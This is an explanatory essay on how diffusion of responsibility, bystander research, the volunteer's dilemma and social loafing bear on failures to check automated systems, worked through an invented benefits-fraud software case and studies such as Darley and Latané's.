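# Diffusion of responsibility and unchecked automated systems: what social psychology explains about organizational failures

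## What it means to say that everyone assumed someone else had checked

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel or act less responsible for a task when they believe that others share it. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) used the idea to explain why people who witness an emergency may do nothing about it. People now also apply it to failures of automated systems in which the engineers who built the system, the officials who bought it and the staff who ran it all believed that somebody else had checked it. Studies of bystanders, of obedience to authority, and of shared decisions and shared checks all bear on that pattern. Much of the classic evidence comes from laboratories, and how far it applies to an engineering team or a benefits office is an open question.

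### An invented case

In an invented example, an agency that pays unemployment benefit buys software to flag claims that may be fraudulent. The software compares the weekly earnings a claimant declares with the pay employers report, and flags any mismatch. The vendor developed it in a place where employers report pay every week. In the agency's region they report every quarter, so the software divides the quarter's pay by 13. One claimant earns 6,500 in five weeks, loses her job, and truthfully declares no earnings for the remaining eight. The software calculates that she earned 500 a week for the whole quarter and flags her.

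The agency runs the software on trial for a month before sending any letters. During the trial, the vendor's engineer, the agency's procurement officer, or the caseworker who handles the flags could alone hold the letters back by reporting a fault. None of them looks for one, and the agency then sends letters demanding repayment to thousands of honest claimants.

| | What the person believes | What the person could have checked | What it would have cost |
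|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The buyer will test the software on local claims, since only the buyer holds them | Whether the flags match the known outcomes of a few hundred closed claims | Two weeks' work and a data-sharing agreement |
| Procurement officer | The vendor has tested it, and has given an assurance of its accuracy | Which data the accuracy figure came from, and whether it holds for local claims | One email for the first, three weeks of an analyst's time for the second |
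| Caseworker | Both the vendor and the agency tested it before it reached her desk | The payslips behind a dozen flagged claims | An afternoon |

Each of these beliefs is reasonable on its own. The engineer is right that the agency holds the claims, and the vendor's assurance is true, at least for the vendor's own data.

The scale is also realistic. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that an earlier fraud-detection system in the state led to charges of misrepresentation against more than 40,000 people in its first two years. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

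Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a case in which a local check was carried out. Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to select applications for investigation and trained it on 3,400 of its past investigations. When the city's analysts tested the first version in May 2022, they found it nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. They ran the same test on the human caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. The analysts adjusted the training data, which seemed to remove the model's nationality bias, but the model still fell short in a pilot on live applications, and the city abandoned the project. The city government was both builder and buyer, which probably made it harder for either side to assume that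 the other had done the testing.

### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for the letters?" has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. For the benefits case, it is simpler to treat legal and moral responsibility together, as blame afterwards, and to add felt responsibility, which is not one of the paper's four.

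Porter and colleagues suggest that a person causally contributes to an outcome if their conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for it. Here the set consists of the faulty division by 13 and three failures to report it. If any one of these had been absent, the letters would have stayed in the drawer, so each of the three people is a cause, though none is the sole cause.

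A different measure gives a different answer about the caseworker. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the causal share of a person who works with an automated aid as

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action, Y is the aid's classification, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the aid's output is known. A caseworker who sends a letter on every flag, and never otherwise, scores 0. One whose decisions bear no relation to the flags scores 1. So the caseworker who follows every flag is a cause of the letters, because she could have stopped them, and yet her share in deciding who gets one is nil.

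Assigned duty is what a rule, contract or job description requires of someone. Suppose the contract requires the customer to validate the software in its own environment, and the agency's rules give this job to the procurement officer. Even a duty this clear on paper can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, lists duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. If nobody sent the officer that page of the contract, that is enough to explain why she didn't test the software.

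Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that a task is theirs. Organizational researchers have mostly studied a related idea, felt accountability, which is the expectation that some audience will evaluate one's conduct and reward or punish it. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews that work and treats felt accountability as a state of mind, which can differ between two people under the same formal rules. The officer may know that the rules assign her the test and still feel, with the vendor's assurance in her file, that the matter is closed. People can also feel responsible for a task that no rule assigns them. A second caseworker who once saw a claimant lose a flat over a mistaken letter might open a dozen payslips, though no rule tells her to, because she would feel that the next mistake was hers.

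There is some evidence that formal and felt responsibility differ in real offices. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Felt Accountability*, surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries and received 496 complete responses. An agency's legal type, which fixes its formal distance from the parent ministry, had no detectable relation to how accountable its head felt. Felt accountability was related to how often the agency reported to the ministry and how likely its head thought sanctions and rewards were. The survey measured accountability to a ministry rather than responsibility for a particular check, and a single survey cannot show whether the reporting or the feeling came first. Still, it suggests that an organization chart can be a poor guide to how accountable people feel. Similarly, in Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, participants' ratings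 of their own responsibility rose and fell with the share they were predicted to contribute. Giving the caseworker the final decision on paper may therefore change neither what she contributes nor how responsible she feels.

Blame is assigned last, and it can fall on almost any of the causes. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. They also describe how blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the benefits office, blame would most obviously fall on the caseworker, whose name is on the letters.

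Blame also affects what people report about themselves. In *Judgments of Responsibility Versus Accountability*, a study of 286 working adults, people held others more responsible than themselves for the same workplace mistakes, though not more deserving of punishment. So if each of the three points to the other two, an inquiry learns little about what any of them felt during the trial month, because people who had felt fully responsible at the time might well say the same thing.

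### Two meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion of responsibility" has a behavioural meaning and a formal one, and an argument can shift from one to the other unnoticed. In the behavioural meaning, someone who would act if alone does not act in a group. The formal meaning comes from recent work in logic. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Diffusion occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. The paper's example is a bill that the US President vetoes and Congress then fails to save by overriding the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and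 colleagues, 2026), a study of groups of AI agents, points out that a result about the formal notion need not predict anything about the behavioural one.

The benefits case fits the formal definition, since each of the three could have held back the letters. Whether it fits the behavioural definition depends on what the procurement officer would have done had she believed that nobody else would test the software, which the story doesn't tell us. If she would have assigned an analyst to test it, then her belief that someone else would do so changed her conduct. But she may have had forty contracts to close by the end of the month and would have signed regardless. In that case, there was no behavioural diffusion on her part, even though all three people could still have prevented the harm.

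*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a starker case of formal diffusion, taken from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories stand on a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute, and both do. Either could have saved the fish by abstaining, so there is formal diffusion whatever the owners' motives. The owners may never have heard of each other, and each might have polluted even if theirs had been the only factory on the river.

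Behaviour can also change when responsibility has not formally been diffused. In Darley and Latané's experiment, students heard what sounded like a seizure over an intercom and were less likely to report it if they believed that others were listening. The other listeners were tape recordings, so only one bystander could fetch help.

Some failures fit neither definition. Suppose the fault shows up only when the vendor runs the agency's claims through the software, and nobody can stop the letters without the result of that test. The vendor and the agency must then cooperate to run the test, so neither could have prevented the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Their example is a prisoner's petition for clemency that succeeds only if a board and a governor both support it. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed a different result.

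Naumov and Tao also prove that when agents act in turn and each sees all the earlier moves, a procedure avoids formal diffusion only if every course of events reaches a point at which one agent can settle the outcome alone. With two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. For the agency, avoiding diffusion would mean taking away the power of at least two of the three people to stop a bad launch, which would not clearly be an improvement. Organizations use human redundancy, having several people perform the same check, so that any one of them can catch what the others miss, and formal diffusion is a by-product. The psychological explanation relies on diffusion in the behavioural sense, and supporting it requires evidence that this kind of diffusion occurred.

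### The explanation as five premises

The claim that diffusion of responsibility explains the missed check depends on five premises, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Believing that others share a task lowers felt responsibility. Experiments that measured the feeling directly, and found it unchanged as the number of people grew, would count against this. People's accounts of their own motives are weaker evidence either way: Darley and Latané's participants were aware of the other listeners but thought they had made no difference. There is a complication too. Darley and Latané listed the thought that somebody else must already be acting as a separate reason for doing nothing. The caseworker may feel strongly responsible for honest claimants and still see no point in repeating a test that she believes two other people have done. If most missed checks come from that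 belief, they do not depend on this premise, and the cure is accurate information about who tested what.

2. Lower felt responsibility reduces checking. The premise would be in trouble if people who felt little responsibility checked as thoroughly as anyone else, say because a supervisor counts the checks, or if raising the feeling left the checking as it was. Opening payslips is dull, repeated work, quite unlike a single call for help, so evidence about emergencies does not settle the matter.

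3. The reduction is large enough to cancel the benefit of having more people. If each of *n* people independently catches a fault with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula Darley and Latané used to estimate a victim's chance of getting help. Say that a lone checker would catch the fault 80% of the time. Two checkers are then no better than one only if each one's chance falls to about 55%, and three only if it falls to about 42%. Groups that caught more faults than individuals, even though each member did less, would count against the premise: diffusion would be a real cost of redundancy, but extra people would still make a missed check rarer. The assumption of independence matters a good deal here. Three people who all rely on the same vendor report will tend to miss the same fault, and then there was less benefit to cancel in the first place.

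4. Engineers, buyers and operators stand in the relevant respects where the experimental subjects stood. Darley and Latané's students faced a sudden emergency among anonymous voices, with no assigned duty and no way to confer. The three people in the benefits case have job descriptions, a month and a telephone. The obedience studies, in which an experimenter in authority instructed people to hurt someone, resemble the office in other ways and differ from it in others, since the vendor gives the procurement officer an assurance and no orders. What would count against the premise is an effect that shrinks or vanishes once people have a named duty, relevant training or the means to ask each other what has been done.

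5. This, and not some other cause, accounts for the missed checks in real failures. The rivals include lack of time or skill, a contract that gives the test to nobody, and automation bias, which is the use of a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. The problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them can fairly be held responsible for it, is a further candidate, although it concerns the justice of blame and could arise even where everyone had checked with care. Evidence against the premise would include failures in which the only person with the job of checking did not check, and failures in which someone did check, reported the fault and met with indifference. For the procurement officer, the telling comparison is with software she bought from a vendor that gave no assurance at all. If she left that untested as well, the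 assurance is not what stopped her.

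## The bystander effect and its three mechanisms

Research on emergencies led to the idea that believing others will help can keep a person from acting. In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people in Queens had watched from their apartments while a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none of them had called the police in time. Much of that report was wrong, but it prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to study why witnesses fail to help. In the newspaper's account, the neighbours could see lights and figures in other windows, so each knew that others were watching but could not tell what they were doing. Darley and Latané suspected that the presence of other witnesses mattered more than the apathy or city life that commentators blamed. To test this, they recreated the situation of the separate apartments in a laboratory.

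### A seizure over the intercom

In Darley and Latané's experiment, each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. An experimenter told her that she would discuss the personal problems of college life with other students, and that the separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment. The rooms actually concealed that the other voices were tape recordings. The experimenter promised not to listen in, so that nobody obviously in charge would hear what followed. A switching device left only one microphone on at a time, for about two minutes.

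The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet, and then his microphone cut out. The student could not hear the others' reactions or talk to them. She could stay where she was or go and find somebody. Darley and Latané isolated the witnesses because they wanted to measure the effect of merely knowing that others were there. If the witnesses had been able to see or hear one another, a failure to help might have come from the others' calm behaviour.

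| Witnesses, as the student believed | Students | Reported by the end of the fit | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (herself alone) | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

This comparison rests on only 52 students, and the 31% represents four people out of 13, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap remained when people had more time. Within the six minutes that the experimenters waited, every lone witness reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others had heard it. Of all the students who reported it, 95% did so within the first three minutes.

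Students were just as quick to report whether they believed the other witness was a man or a woman. A witness who said he was a premedical student with emergency-ward experience had no detectable effect either, although only five students heard that version. Students' scores on scales of authoritarianism, alienation and social responsibility did not predict who would help.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. Hortensius and de Gelder give distress a larger role, arguing that the presence of others increases a bystander's distress and makes her freeze or withdraw. They also think the strength of this effect depends on her personality. The personality scales used in the 1968 experiment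 showed no such link, but they did not measure how easily a person becomes distressed.

### Smoke in the waiting room

In the same year, Latane and Darley (1968) reported an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* in which people could see each other. Students were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a wall vent. Within four minutes there was enough smoke to interfere with breathing. According to Nida (2024), in *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, 75% of students who waited alone reported the smoke, compared with 38% of groups of three real participants and 10% of students who waited with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to do nothing.

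The students who said nothing had found harmless explanations for the smoke, including steam, air-conditioning vapour and even "truth gas". Witnesses in the seizure experiment mostly understood what was happening and hesitated over what to do, whereas many of the students in the smoke study seem to have persuaded themselves that there was no emergency. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while working out whether something is wrong, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that nothing is.

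### Five steps and where each mechanism works

Latané and Darley later described helping as a sequence of five steps. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for helping, know what to do, and do it. A bystander who fails at any step will not help, so inaction can have different causes.

Pluralistic ignorance affects how bystanders interpret the event, and diffusion of responsibility affects whether they take responsibility for helping. Evaluation apprehension, the fear of looking foolish, mostly affects the last step, acting. *Empowering bystanders*, an article that applies the model to academic bullying, describes last-minute doubts that can stop someone who has already decided to act. But the fear also depends on interpretation, because a person who is certain that the emergency is real has less reason to expect embarrassment.

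The seizure experiment comes close to isolating diffusion of responsibility, because the student could not see how the other listeners reacted and they could not watch her. The smoke study does not isolate pluralistic ignorance in the same way. Three people in a room can take one another's calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless, but each can also leave the reporting to the others or keep quiet for fear of making a fuss.

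Schwartz and Gottlieb (1976), in *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, separated all three mechanisms. They exposed 72 male Israeli students to a violent theft staged during a sham discussion. Some participants could tell that the other bystanders were not reacting and, independently, some believed that the others knew how they themselves were reacting. A further group believed they were the only witnesses. The mere existence of other bystanders reduced helping, as diffusion of responsibility predicts. Knowing that the others were doing nothing slowed helping, and this effect appeared before the other two, which fits its place in the sequence. But participants helped more when they believed the others knew how they were reacting, the opposite of what the fear of looking foolish would suggest.

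*Bystander anonymity and reactions to emergencies* (1980), by the same researchers, offers an explanation based on two later experiments with 179 students. It concludes that concern about being judged can increase or reduce helping, depending on what the bystander thinks the others expect. A caseworker who thinks her colleagues would admire her for opening payslips might open them, while one who cares just as much about their opinion but thinks they would resent the delay might not.

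The cleanest test of diffusion may be one with children. *Young children show the bystander effect in helping situations* (Ploetner, Over and Carpenter, 2015) found that five-year-olds nearly always helped an experimenter when they were alone, but did so significantly less often when other potential helpers were present. The reduction disappeared when the others sat behind a barrier and could not have helped. Shyness cannot explain this, since the children had an audience in both cases, and neither can the others' lack of concern. The children's behavior depended on whether someone else was able to help. Ploetner and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of diffused responsibility, but it would look the same if the children felt just as responsible and expected someone else to step in.

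### Whether the victim is worse off

A victim cares whether anyone helps, and much less about how likely any particular witness is to do so. With the rates from the seizure experiment, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* gives these chances that at least one witness acts:

- one witness: 85%
- two witnesses: 1 − 0.38^2, or about 86%
- five witnesses: 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%

By the end of the fit, a group of five hesitant witnesses would have been about as likely to help the victim as one witness who believed she was alone, but the help would have come later. Darley and Latané calculated that within 45 seconds, a lone witness would have helped in about half of cases and a group of five in none. After the first minute, the chance of help was high regardless of the number of witnesses.

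In this experiment, diffusion almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having four extra people. That is just enough to support the third premise of the argument about missed checks, but the figure for five people was calculated from the formula rather than observed in real groups.

The smoke study used real groups, so it measured the group rate directly, and the result was much worse. If three people had each been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, at least one would have done so about 98% of the time. Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, half the rate for a single person. Seeing other people do nothing seems to have discouraged people from acting far more than knowing that others were there, although the two experiments also differed in how clear the emergency was.

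Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, found a similar divide across the early literature. In 1981, Latané and Nida reviewed more than 50 studies, comparing how often victims got help from groups and from lone bystanders. Stalder corrected one of their averages, because they had divided the sum of 24 rates by 23. After the correction, victims got help from groups 89% of the time and from lone bystanders 82% of the time in studies where bystanders knew of each other but could not communicate. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the chance of help rose with the size of the group.

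The results were less favourable to victims where bystanders could see or talk to each other. In the studies with real groups, lone bystanders helped 61% of the time, while at least one person helped in 51% of pairs and 58% of groups of five. Stalder found no correlation between group size and the victim's chance of getting help under these conditions, but a direct comparison still showed that victims were less likely to get help from groups than from lone bystanders. Individuals were less likely to help in larger groups whether or not they could communicate.

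Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility may be too weak on its own to outweigh the advantage of having more bystanders. The 89% figure is limited evidence for this because it also assumes that bystanders act independently. In those studies, the people whom participants took to be fellow bystanders were usually absent or working for the experimenter. Three studies of requests for help sent over the internet provide better evidence, since two of them used real groups. They also found that individuals responded less in larger groups, while the person asking was more likely to get an answer.

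### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists and sociologists often explain the same behaviour without assuming any change in how responsible people feel. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of *n* people can give up *c* to provide a benefit *b* to everyone in the group, including themselves, where *b* is larger than *c*. A person alone should always volunteer, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. One volunteer is enough, so when others are present, each person would prefer that somebody else volunteered.

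Suppose that each person abstains with probability *q*. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining yields *b* unless all the others abstain too, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). People will mix the two only if they are equally good, and setting them equal gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.2), each person in a group of two abstains 20% of the time, and nobody acts in 4% of cases. In a group of five, each abstains about 67% of the time, and nobody acts in about 13% of cases. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. The victim is therefore worse off with more bystanders, even though they all want the victim to get help and none of them is confused or embarrassed.

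The seizure results do not fit the formula especially well. A cost ratio of 0.38 would reproduce the 62% of students who reported when they thought there was one other witness. It also implies that about 21% should have reported when they thought there were four others, but 31% did. With 13 students, that gap could easily be chance, but earlier laboratory tests cited in *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) also found that people volunteered more often than the theory predicts, although they volunteered less in larger groups. In experiments with groups of up to 300, adding people to an already very large group made no difference.

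In Campos-Mercade's own experiment, 80 people in Copenhagen played a game with a victim, who started with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped. There were one, two or four bystanders, and the first to help lost four points. In the main rounds, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait for somebody else to help.

| Bystanders | Helped at once | Never willing to help | Victims who got help |
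|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Larger groups mainly made bystanders willing to wait longer before helping. The average was about 5.5 seconds for someone alone, 9.5 in a pair and 11 in a group of four. The share who refused to help at all rose much less. Campos-Mercade argues that people who no longer felt responsible would have refused outright, whereas people who wait still mean to help if nobody else does.

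The victims did better in larger groups, contrary to the simple model. Campos-Mercade attributes this to about 30% of participants being unwilling to help anyone. A single bystander may be one of these people, but it is very unlikely that all four bystanders in a group are. The simple model does not account for this because it treats everyone as equally willing to help.

### A feeling or a calculation

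The waiting in Campos-Mercade's game is good evidence that calculating what other people will do can produce a bystander effect on its own, but it is weaker evidence about Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment. Participants in the game knew exactly how much the victim was losing, which removed pluralistic ignorance and most reasons for embarrassment, and they knew they would not pay if someone else helped first. Darley and Latané's students had no comparable reason to wait after the microphone cut out, because they could not find out whether anybody had gone for help. The game also did not measure felt responsibility, and someone who felt somewhat less responsible might wait longer before helping and be more likely to refuse.

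*The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment by Kyle Thomas and colleagues that makes the strategic account harder to dismiss. More than 2,000 people recruited online played merchants who earned a dollar a day. Occasionally the market manager needed help from one merchant, who would lose half a day's earnings by helping. If nobody helped, every merchant lost the whole dollar. When a loudspeaker announced the request to everyone, players helped less in groups of five than in groups of two.

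The researchers then varied who knew what. A player was more likely to help when she knew that only she had heard of the request, and less likely when the others had also heard of it but did not know that she had. In the second case, she seems to reason that merchants who think they are the only ones informed will probably act, so she can leave it to them. The number of people present cannot explain these differences. However, the merchants were protecting their own money, and people may have different motives when a stranger is having a seizure or a claimant's benefits are at stake.

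*Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* reports a Spanish study in which 806 people read about an incident that only they had witnessed and 752 read a version with other witnesses. People who read the version with other witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility lower, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and judged the incident slightly less severe. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to call the police, confront the attacker or help the victim. This is modest direct evidence that sharing a task lowers felt responsibility, but it does not support the next premise, that feeling less responsible changes what people do. However, answers about an imagined incident are a poor guide to conduct in a real one.

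Both processes probably operate, in proportions that vary by setting. Accurate information about who has tested what may not correct both. An engineer who has come to feel that testing is the buyer's concern might still not test after learning that the buyer has no plan to do so.

### Danger, cameras and the Genovese story

The individual effect has held up well over many studies. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants, in research from the 1960s to 2010. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation. As a rough guide, if half of lone bystanders would help, about 36% of individuals would help when others are present. If two such people acted independently, the victim would have a 59% chance of being helped, compared with 50% from one person alone. The average effect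 therefore only partly cancels the benefit of a second person.

The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the other bystanders knew each other, or were ordinary participants rather than assistants told to stay passive. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and that other bystanders can offer physical support. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with another person did. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%.

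*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a video analysis of witnesses to a police killing, cites the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. Fischer and colleagues' own summary is more cautious. They report a weaker effect in dangerous situations generally and no negative effect in certain ones.

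In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied victims' chances of getting help, using surveillance footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The disputes ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander intervened by making calming gestures, stepping between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or looking after a victim. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

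On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The typical victim got help even though most bystanders did nothing. The recordings cannot show whether each person would have been more likely to step in alone, so they do not contradict the experiments. PsyPost also notes that the definition of intervention was broad enough to include a calming touch, that many bystanders in these nightlife districts may have been drinking, and that the link with the number of people present is only a correlation.

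Later camera studies have shifted attention to what bystanders do together. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of digital methods, summarizes work in which larger groups were better at calming aggression because their members coordinated. The formula assumes that people act independently, so groups that coordinate may do better than it suggests, just as the people in the smoke-filled room did worse. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a programme that aims to examine such coordination in 4,000 recordings and in virtual reality.

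The murder of Kitty Genovese, which prompted research on the bystander effect, fits the effect poorly. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compared the newspaper's story with trial records and other legal documents, and found no evidence for the 38 eyewitnesses in the story. Three people testified that they had seen Genovese and her attacker together, but none of them had seen the stabbing. One had noticed two people standing close together and gone back to bed. Another shouted loudly enough to drive the attacker away, after which Genovese got up and walked out of sight. The second and fatal attack took place in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could have seen it. Several residents later claimed that people had called the police.

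Manning and colleagues stress that the error does not undermine the experiments, whose validity depends on their own results. But the story had been the main reason to think that diffusion could keep every one of dozens of witnesses from helping a victim. The trial evidence suggests that interpretation mattered more, because several witnesses saw too little to know what was happening. All ten of the popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told the story in some form, and Nida's 2024 article still repeats the figure of 38 witnesses.

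Recent questionnaire studies also find that the effect depends on the action. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were less likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if there were other witnesses, but their willingness to confront the harasser or ask others for help did not change. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* asked about a device that gives a shock to restore the heart's rhythm. A crowd made people less willing to run for help or fetch the device, but their willingness to use it was equally low with or without a crowd. Respondents also held back when they thought somebody more competent was there, unlike the few students in 1968 who heard the premedical student.

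### When the emergency is a silent software fault

A witness to a seizure hears it without trying to. The faulty division by 13 in the benefits software goes unnoticed until somebody opens the payslips, because a wrong flag looks the same as a right one. This changes the order of the five steps, since a person must take responsibility for looking before she can notice a problem or interpret it. Diffusion could do more harm here than in the laboratory, where the students on the intercom heard a man choking and had to struggle with their consciences. A caseworker who leaves the checking to others may never see the evidence that would trouble her.

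The camera studies themselves give some reason to think their encouraging findings may not apply to offices. The researchers suggested that the overall rate of helping depends on whether there is any sign of a conflict that needs intervention, not on the level of danger (Medical Xpress, 2019). There is no such sign during the agency's trial month, because the harm lies in the future and the claimants do not yet know about it. The experiments found the largest bystander effects where danger was low, which is some reason to expect people to be more inhibited about checking software than about intervening in a street fight. However, none of those experiments involved checking for a fault that might not exist.

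Pluralistic ignorance also fits this case imperfectly, because it requires people to hide private doubts. Employees who stay silent about problems they know of may be doing this, but the engineer and the procurement officer have no doubts to hide. Each is calm because each believes the other is handling the matter. When the officer takes the vendor's calm as a good sign, she is right that the vendor is unworried but wrong to assume that the calm comes from a test on local claims.

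Skill also matters more in testing software than it did in Darley and Latané's experiment. A listener's medical training made no difference there, and they thought this was because anybody could walk down the corridor and find the experimenter. Testing the software takes data, time and some technical knowledge, so it is more like using a defibrillator than calling for help. The officer may hold back because someone else is involved, the vendor, who knows more than she does. But she may also hold back because she doesn't know how to run the test, which would be true even if she were the only person involved.

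The effort required differs in a similar way. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone values the result more than the effort it takes, so anyone would act if alone. The engineer's test takes two weeks, and most of its benefit goes to claimants he will never meet. If the test is worth less to him than the two weeks, he will skip it whether or not there is a buyer, and the number of people involved doesn't explain his choice. The caseworker's afternoon with the payslips fits the dilemma much better, because it takes so little time that she might well have done it if she had believed nobody else would.

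Finally, Nida argues that talking to the other people present can remove the bystander effect, because it clarifies what is happening. The procurement officer can ask the vendor whether anyone has run the software on local claims, and an honest answer would correct her belief before any letters went out. The laboratory studies do not show how often people in her position ask.

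## Whether a second person makes the checking of automation safer

Unlike answering a call for help, checking an automated system is repeated work. When people share such work, it can suffer from social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task with others than they would alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Social loafing can also affect mental work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people use automated aids, describes an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

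Organizations still rely heavily on second checkers. Two pilots watch the autopilot, and two radiologists read the same mammogram. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a guide to that article of the EU's AI Act, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions based on remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some police and border work. Rules like this assume that the second person's checking outweighs any drop in the first person's effort.

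### Why a second checker might do less

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, has run or co-run most of the experiments on loafing among people who check automation. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) writes that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work only duplicates someone else's. A double check easily meets all of these conditions. If neither person raises an alarm, a supervisor cannot tell which of them looked, and the second check is meant to duplicate the first.

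People may also work harder together than alone when they can compete with each other, or when they think a weak partner needs help.

In a 1993 review of this research, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams explained loafing by proposing that people exert themselves in a group only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about a result they value (as described in Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*). One diligent person can usually check an automated process completely, so a second person may reasonably expect to add little.

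This account does not involve responsibility. An experiment in which people check less when they have a partner therefore supports the second premise, that lower felt responsibility reduces checking, only if it also shows that those people felt less responsible.

### How much loafing it takes to waste a second checker

By the same formula as for bystanders, two independent checkers who each catch 70% of faults catch 91% between them, and three catch 97.3%.

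If the two loaf, the gain shrinks. It disappears when each one's rate has fallen to 1 − √0.3, or about 45%. The size of the fall that cancels the gain depends on how good the lone checker was:

| Lone checker catches | Two independent checkers catch | Gain disappears if each falls to | Fall in each person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 23% | 44% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 78% | 18% |

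A second checker is therefore most likely to add little where a single checker would already have done well. This helps make sense of the experiments, which seem at first to contradict each other.

All of these figures assume that checkers miss faults independently. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, points out that redundancy cannot push the chance of failure below the chance of an event that defeats every component at once. Suppose that 20% of faults do not show up in the vendor's data, and that both checkers look only at that data. Each catches 87.5% of the remaining faults, which is again 70% overall. Together they catch about 79% rather than 91%, even though neither has loafed, and even a hundred such checkers could not exceed 80%. The division by 13 in the benefits software is a fault that the vendor's data would not reveal, since it causes no errors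 on the vendor's own claims.

### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists Sagan's three reasons: a single fault might disable all the guards, guards might shirk because they rely on each other, and people might overcompensate for the added protection by taking greater risks.

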